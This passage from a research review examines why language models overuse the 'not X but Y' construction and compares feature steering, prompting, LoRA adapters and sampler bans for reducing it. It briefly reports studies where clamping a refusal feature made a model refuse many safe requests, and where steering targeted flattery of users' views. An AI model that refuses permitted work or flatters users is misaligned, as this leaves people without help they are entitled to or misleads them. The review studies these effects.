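Liu and colleagues make their causal claim only for whole sets of features. A feature can belong to a set without contributing to stories, and this may be true of some members. For example, the strength of one Gemma feature labeled "punctuation and sentence endings" had a correlation of 0.86 with the ratings, perhaps only because stories contain more short sentences. The groups within a set also overlap in their effects. In Gemma, ablating the agency features lowered the rating for events in stories by 1.96, more than the 1.55 from ablating the event features.

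Smaller sets have been enough to imitate a particular translator. Scalena, Sarti and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Large Language Models for Machine Translation Personalization*, used seven novels, each in a different language and each with two published English translations. They first trained classifiers to tell apart the two human translations and a model's version. The classifiers averaged 86 percent accuracy, so each translator had a style that a program could recognise.

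The researchers used the chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B and of Gemma 2 with 2 and 9 billion parameters. To choose a layer, they gave Gemma example translations by people or by a model and trained probes on the last token of the prompt to predict whether the new translation would look human. The probes were up to about 95 percent accurate, and the best layers were 13 in the smaller Gemma and 21 in the larger.

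They then took 20 passages and recorded which features fired when the model read the target translator's version and the machine version of each. They kept the 40 features that best distinguished the two versions, as measured by mutual information, which is how much knowing a feature's strength reduces uncertainty about which version the model has read. While the model translated new passages, they moved these features towards their average strength for the target translator. This raised features typical of the translator and lowered those typical of the machine.

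Scalena and colleagues report that the steered translations came closer to the target style than those from the other methods they tested, with no loss of translation quality. This shows that the 40 features, which were chosen because they detect the style, can also produce it when used together. It doesn't show which features matter or which of the translator's habits they reproduce. The classifier scores the style as a whole, so changes in vocabulary could raise the score without any change in sentence structure.

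In Blackwell's study, too, groups had much larger effects than single features. In layer 16 of the Marcus Aurelius model, the largest group effect was 1.449, compared with 0.207 for the strongest feature among those active only in the fine-tuned model. But that group contained 81 features, so the gap doesn't show that its members work together in any special way.

These studies all chose features by how they respond to text. *Surgical Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation* (2026) compares that approach with choosing components by their effect on the output, using attention heads rather than features. It takes pairs of long answers that differ in one respect, such as verse and prose, and estimates how much each head contributes to the difference. In three models, steering a few heads chosen this way worked better on refusal, flattery of the user's views, and style than steering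 heads chosen with correlational probes. This supports ranking candidate features for "not X but Y" by attribution, although the result may not carry over from heads to SAE features.

### Style features in preference training

If preference training makes models overuse the construction, it should strengthen the features that produce it. Two methods can identify which features a preference signal favours.

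*The Anatomy of Alignment* uses reinforcement learning on ranked pairs of answers to train a small added network that steers a model. The network sets how much to raise or lower each SAE feature, while the model's own weights stay fixed. It learned to rely disproportionately on features for style and formatting, compared with features for concepts such as honesty.

DSPA (dynamic SAE steering for preference alignment) steers a model without adding a network. It compares the features active in preferred and rejected answers, relates the differences to features of the prompt, and adjusts the relevant features while the model writes. The directions it found mainly concerned discourse and style.

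DSPA's directions come from comparing answers, so a style feature could appear there because better answers also tend to have a certain style. The other method gives stronger evidence that changing style features is an effective way to raise the score on the preference task, because the network kept changes that improved that score. This fits with the finding that reward models often give higher scores to sentences containing a contrast.

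Neither result explains why models write "not X but Y" so often. The style category is broad enough to cover headings, bullet points, length and tone, and nothing links the favoured features to this construction. Ordinary preference training also changes the model's weights, and it could reach the same score in ways that an SAE doesn't capture. To test for a link, a researcher could steer separately with each of the style features that the added network raises most and count how often the model writes "not X but Y".

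Style and honesty may also be hard to separate here. Zamaraeva and colleagues describe a contrast they call a disavowal, in which writers decline a stronger claim about their own work, as in "a hypothesis rather than a tested mechanism". When GPT-6-sol revised its papers in response to a review, the share of its sampled "rather than" phrases that were disavowals rose from 6 to 26 percent. In papers by two Claude models, it rose from 11 to 23 percent. A feature for admitting limits might therefore promote the same words as a feature for persuasive prose, and a researcher who looked only at features labelled as style would miss the first.

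The open models with published training stages are of limited help. When writing papers from 2026 abstracts, Tülu 3 8B used "rather than" 4.4 times per 10,000 words after supervised fine-tuning, 2.2 times after preference training and 2.1 times in the final model. These papers contain too few cases to show that the rate really fell. Three Claude models, given the same abstracts, used the phrase 10.3 to 11.9 times per 10,000 words in their first drafts. Comparing features before and after preference training would be most informative in a model that acquires the habit at that stage. Zamaraeva and colleagues also see a need for a model that has the habit and a known training history.

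### How models process "not"

On a benchmark of factual negation by Yoon and colleagues, recent models gave the same answer with and without the negation in 37 to 71 percent of cases. For example, a model asked "What is not the capital of Spain?" might still answer "Madrid". When a model answers correctly, certain attention heads and MLP neurons suppress the retrieval of "Madrid" and promote a favoured alternative of the same kind, such as "Paris".

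*How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) found two mechanisms for handling negation in Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. One suppresses the concept that follows "not". The other, which has the larger effect, builds a representation of the whole negated phrase, so that "not gas", for example, becomes a vector that promotes words for liquids and solids. Many wrong answers came from attention in the late layers, which promotes simple shortcuts learned in pre-training. Ablating the attention modules responsible greatly improved accuracy on questions with negation, so the models already contained parts that handled "not" correctly.

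These mechanisms could help a model complete a correction. After "The library is not a luxury", the representation of "not a luxury" might promote "necessity", just as "not gas" promotes "liquid". The preference for an alternative of the same kind would also explain why Y so often belongs to the same category as X.

These mechanisms don't explain why the model writes "not" in the first place, because they respond to a "not" that is already in the text. The choice to negate happens one token earlier. In the factual experiments, the person asking the question has made that choice, but in chatbot prose the model makes it, often when nobody has suggested the idea it negates.

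A rhetorical "not" can also deny something true. A model that ignores "not" in a question about capitals gets the answer wrong. But in "This isn't a workout, it's a way of life", the product is a workout, and the sentence denies this to make the second half sound more important. A mechanism for avoiding false answers wouldn't lead the model to write it. "Not only X but Y" affirms X, so suppressing X would be wrong. Some variants, such as "A library is more than a building", contain no "not", while *How Language Models Process Negation* covers only explicit markers of negation.

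To separate the two parts, a researcher could ablate the heads and neurons for factual negation while a model writes persuasive prose, then measure how often the model begins a correction and what it writes for Y. If these components only help complete the construction, "not" should appear about as often as before, but Y should fit X less well. If "not" becomes much rarer, the mechanisms for reading and writing negation must overlap more than the current evidence suggests.

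## Does acting on features reduce a construction better than prompting or retraining?

On current evidence, acting on features probably does not reduce a construction better than prompting or retraining. Researchers have greatly reduced the corrective construction with a one-line instruction, with a little extra training and with a filter on the output. Nobody appears to have tried to reduce it by editing SAE features. For other behaviours, feature edits have usually given less control than a prompt and done more damage. Features are more promising as a way to find out why a model writes the construction.

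### Instructions, selection and rewriting

Boggia had three sizes of Claude write 72 Italian texts. Half the prompts included an extra line telling the model to write affirmatively and avoid "not X but Y" and similar phrasings.

| Genre | Without the line, per 10,000 words | With the line | Reduction | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oratory | 39.6 | 10.9 | 72% | 0.03 |
| Argumentative essay | 56.9 | 17.2 | 70% | 0.004 |
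| Promotional | 32.3 | 16.8 | 48% | 0.43 |

The two larger models stopped using the construction altogether, while the smallest, Haiku, only halved its rate. If the texts were of similar length, Haiku still used it about 33 times per 10,000 words in oratory and 52 times in essays. The reduced average rates for oratory and essays are close to Boggia's human figures of about 14 and 12 only because they combine these different results.

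Boggia also tried two methods that need neither training nor a special prompt. Generating six answers and keeping the one with the fewest corrections lowered the rate from 59.9 to 20.9. Having a model rewrite its draft affirmatively lowered it to zero. Both methods use extra computation, and the results are point estimates from a few prompts. The detector does not count "Y, not X" or "Y rather than X", so it would not detect a switch to those forms like the one GPT-6-sol made when revising its research papers.

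### An adapter with a dial

Boggia's other remedy is a LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adapter, a small set of extra weights trained while the original model stays fixed. For a weight matrix W, the adapted model uses

W′ = W + s B A

where B and A are thin matrices learned in training and s is a scaling coefficient. Setting s to 0 turns the adapter off, and 1 applies it in full.

The first attempt used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on preferences without a separate reward model. After training on 570 pairs of answers, the model ranked the answers well, but its rate of corrections on new prompts rose from 60.3 to 68.9. Boggia then trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to imitate the plain versions in 797 pairs, and the rate fell about 98 percent, from 75.4 to 1.7. The second attempt also used more data and a larger adapter, so the training method may not explain the whole difference.

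Boggia then varied s to look for a setting that matches human writing:

| Scaling coefficient | Oratory | Promotional | Argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64.5 | 68.5 | 51.3 |
| 0.25 | 33.3 | 96.0 | 38.2 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 32.7 | 37.5 |
| 0.75 | 0 | 7.7 | 12.3 |
| 1 | 0 | 14.1 | 0 |

Essays reach the human rate at 0.75, while Boggia estimates that speeches would need about 0.4. Promotional text gets worse before it improves. Each cell includes only 12 texts, so some of this unevenness may be noise. Boggia read some of the outputs and found them coherent, but did not measure whether the adapter also removed useful corrections or changed the meaning.

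### Antislop

Paech and colleagues' sampler goes back to the start of a banned pattern and multiplies the first token's probability by 10^(−10s), where s is now the strength of the ban. At a strength of 0.2, a probability of 0.99 for "tapestry" becomes 0.0099. If the next candidate is "mural" at 0.0005, the sampler rejects it as too improbable and still writes "tapestry". An essay about tapestries can therefore still use the word.

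With text patterns for the "not X but Y" family, the sampler reduced the construction to zero in Qwen3-4B. A strict ban almost guarantees this result, and the test doesn't show which phrasings replaced the construction. Backtracking also slowed generation by 69 percent with 1,000 banned words and phrases and by 96 percent with 8,000, though a list for one construction would be much shorter.

To avoid this cost, the team developed final token preference optimisation (FTPO), which trains the model on the sampler's records of rejected tokens and their alternatives. For an alternative whose logit exceeds the rejected token's by Δ, the loss is

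w × log(1 + e^(m − Δ)), with w = (m − Δ) ÷ m, limited to between 0 and 1

Once the lead reaches the margin m, the weight w is zero and training stops increasing the lead. Two more terms keep the logits, especially those of all other tokens, close to their original values.

In Paech and colleagues' abstract for the 2026 ICLR conference, the headline result is a 90 percent reduction in overused patterns. These are some of the results for Gemma 3 12B, with writing quality scored by GPT-5 and GSM8K measuring school mathematics:

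| Training | Banned patterns removed | Writing quality | Vocabulary diversity | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 67.8 | 100 | 88.8% |
| FTPO, 2,000 patterns | 92% | 68.9 | 101 | 87.6% |
| FTPO, 8,000 patterns | 83% | 67.5 | 95 | 88.9% |
| DPO, 2,000 patterns | 82% | 63.0 | 91 | 84.7% |
| DPO, 8,000 patterns | 81% | 54.6 | 74 | 86.4% |

A more cautious DPO setting preserved quality in a test with 1,000 patterns but removed only 75 percent of them, compared with 94 percent for FTPO. In Llama 3.3 70B, which was easier to damage, the team trained only the output layer and removed 66 percent.

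These lists consisted of words and short phrases, so the 90 percent figure doesn't apply to "not X but Y". The team's patterns for that construction begin at the negation. Training on them would teach the model to avoid "not" or "isn't" at those points, which could make plain negation rarer too.

### Feature steering against the same baselines

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared steering methods on two Gemma 2 chat models. They took 500 concepts for each of four layers from the labels of Gemma Scope features. Each method had to work a concept into answers to unrelated instructions. A language model then gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 points on each of the benchmark's three criteria, and the total was their harmonic mean:

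score = 3 ÷ (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

An answer scored 2, 2 and 1 gets 1.5 overall, and a zero on any of the three makes the overall score zero. Prompting averaged 0.894, LoRA 0.615, steering with a difference of mean activations 0.239, and SAE features 0.165.

Wu and colleagues also replaced the labelled features with the ones that best detected each concept in text. The detection score, where 0.5 is chance, rose from 0.695 to 0.917, but the steering score fell from 0.165 to 0.157. One would expect this if many of the best detectors are input features.

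The benchmark may underestimate SAEs, because many of the automatic labels were poor. It also tests adding a concept, while the aim here is to remove a construction. Prompting may be less reliable for removal, since Paech and colleagues warn that telling a model to avoid certain words can backfire.

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) replied that better labels make SAE features much more effective. They ran posts from Stack Exchange forums through Gemma 2 9B and matched features to the tags users had given the posts, such as "baseball". They discarded features with low output scores, kept the 50 best matches for each forum, and chose a steering strength for each feature. On several forums, steering with these features scored about as well as LoRA did in AxBench, but still below prompting.

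Prompting also scored higher with the new labels, which suggests that these concepts were easier. The LoRA figure came from the original concepts, so the comparison probably favors the features. Features nearly matched prompting on the concept score alone, so most of the remaining gap must come from fluency and following instructions. Jørgensen and Hansen call steering "controlled damage" and see more use for it in research than in products.

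Choosing an SAE whose features are easier to interpret improves steering only a little. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, trained 90 SAEs on three models. They measured interpretability by how well a language model could predict which texts activate a feature, and usefulness for steering by the AxBench score. The rank correlation was 0.30, so in about 65 percent of pairs, the more interpretable SAE steered better.

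Selecting features by their effect on the output helped more. Wang and colleagues amplified each feature and measured how much the model's confidence in its most probable next tokens changed. In Gemma 2 2B, the average steering score was 0.133 without selection, 0.233 with selection by output score and 0.328 with selection by change in confidence. They report that the link between interpretability and steering disappears after selection. However, the correlation they give for this (−0.07) uses each SAE's percentage improvement from selection, not its final score, so it doesn't show that interpretability is irrelevant among the best features.

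These results suggest that, for "not X but Y", a feature's measured effect on the onset token is a better reason to choose it than a convincing label.

### Side effects of steering

In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) held one refusal feature in Microsoft's Phi-3 Mini at a high value and measured what else changed. They compared this with a system prompt asking the model to consider safety. MMLU is a test of general knowledge.

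| Condition | Unsafe requests refused | Safe requests refused | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 58.3% | 6.0% | 68.8% | 82.5% |
| System prompt | 69.5% | 18.1% | 68.0% | 83.5% |
| Feature clamped to 10 | 90.7% | 40.6% | 58.6% | 70.0% |
| Feature clamped to 12 | 96.0% | 68.4% | 36.0% | 35.6% |

The feature produced far more refusals than the prompt did, but it also greatly lowered test scores. Over-refusal doesn't explain the lower scores, because the model never refused a benchmark question. In a small experiment with Gemma 3 12B, Ma and Liang steered with each of three supposed reasoning features. Accuracy on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, fell from 37.9 percent to between 13.6 and 33.3 percent.

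Both experiments amplified features. Ablation changes the activation only where a feature is active, so ablating a feature for corrections might do less harm than amplification. In the storytelling experiments, ablating the narrative features did no extra damage on science questions.

It may also be possible to predict which features will steer badly and avoid them. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* ranked unseen features by how cleanly they were predicted to steer, then tested them on new text. In GPT-2 Small, the top-ranked features had more consistent effects and disturbed fewer other features. Only the improvement in consistency was clear in Pythia-70M, and only the reduction in disturbance to other features was clear in Llama 3.1 8B.

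### Removing a construction and explaining it

A sampler that bans "not X but Y" can remove every instance without showing what causes the construction. An instruction to avoid it is only slightly more informative. It shows that the model can write without the construction, but whatever normally causes it might still be active and suppressed in a later layer.

A correct explanation can also be of little practical use. Suppose three features each independently lead the model to write a correction in 10 percent of its answers. The share of answers with at least one is

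1 − 0.9³ = 27.1%

Ablating one feature lowers this to 1 − 0.9² = 19 percent. The feature is a cause of the construction, but ablating it eliminates only about 30 percent of the affected answers, a much smaller reduction than Boggia's instruction produced in speeches and essays. If other components compensate for the ablation, the reduction will be even smaller.

*Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reports a large gap between reading information from a model's activations and using it. Qwen 2.5 7B recognised only 65 of 144 medical emergencies in patient messages, yet a probe on its activations separated emergencies from harmless cases with a score of 0.982, where 1 is perfect. The researchers found 3,695 SAE features associated with emergencies and clamped the top 20 to their average strength in the cases the model had recognised. This corrected none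 of the 79 missed emergencies.

The gap may be smaller than it looks. Doctors wrote 132 of the 144 emergency cases but only 68 of the 256 harmless ones, and most of the rest were real patient messages. A probe that recognised only who wrote the text would score about 0.83. The SAE was also weak. It was trained on only 400 cases and averaged 1,455 active features per token.

A successful prompt can still help test an explanation. A researcher could add Boggia's instruction and check whether a candidate feature becomes weaker just before where corrections usually begin. They could then keep the instruction but restore the feature to its usual strength. If the corrections return, and restoring random features doesn't bring them back, the instruction probably works partly through that feature.

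### Why zero is the wrong target

Boggia argues for matching the human rate in each genre, because corrections can make an argument clearer and more honest. A phrase that suits a keynote speech may be irritating in a hospital discharge summary. Boggia's English counts also suggest that models may already use the construction less than people do in informal answers, so removing it there would widen the gap. Matching a different rate in each genre requires an adjustable setting, such as the adapter's scaling coefficient, the strength of the sampler's ban or, in principle, a steering coefficient.

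The human rates are uncertain because Boggia's figure for Italian essays comes from one author, the eighteenth-century jurist Cesare Beccaria, and the figure for speeches comes from a small set of public-domain texts.

Matching the human rate also doesn't ensure that the substantive corrections remain. In the Mandarin study by Peng and colleagues, 45.9 percent of the models' uses were substantive. If a model with that share of substantive uses produced the construction 2.5 times as often as people do, deleting 60 percent of its corrections at random would match the human rate but remove 60 percent of the substantive ones. Deleting only the optional and defective corrections would keep all the substantive ones and leave the model at 2.5 × 0.459 = 1.15 times the human rate.

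For a model at 9.2 times the human rate, the same calculation gives 4.2 times, so matching the human rate would require deleting useful corrections too. This estimate is rough because the 45.9 percent is pooled across five models. Exceeding the human rate is a reasonable warning sign of overuse, but removing the corrections that readers don't need is a better goal than matching that rate.
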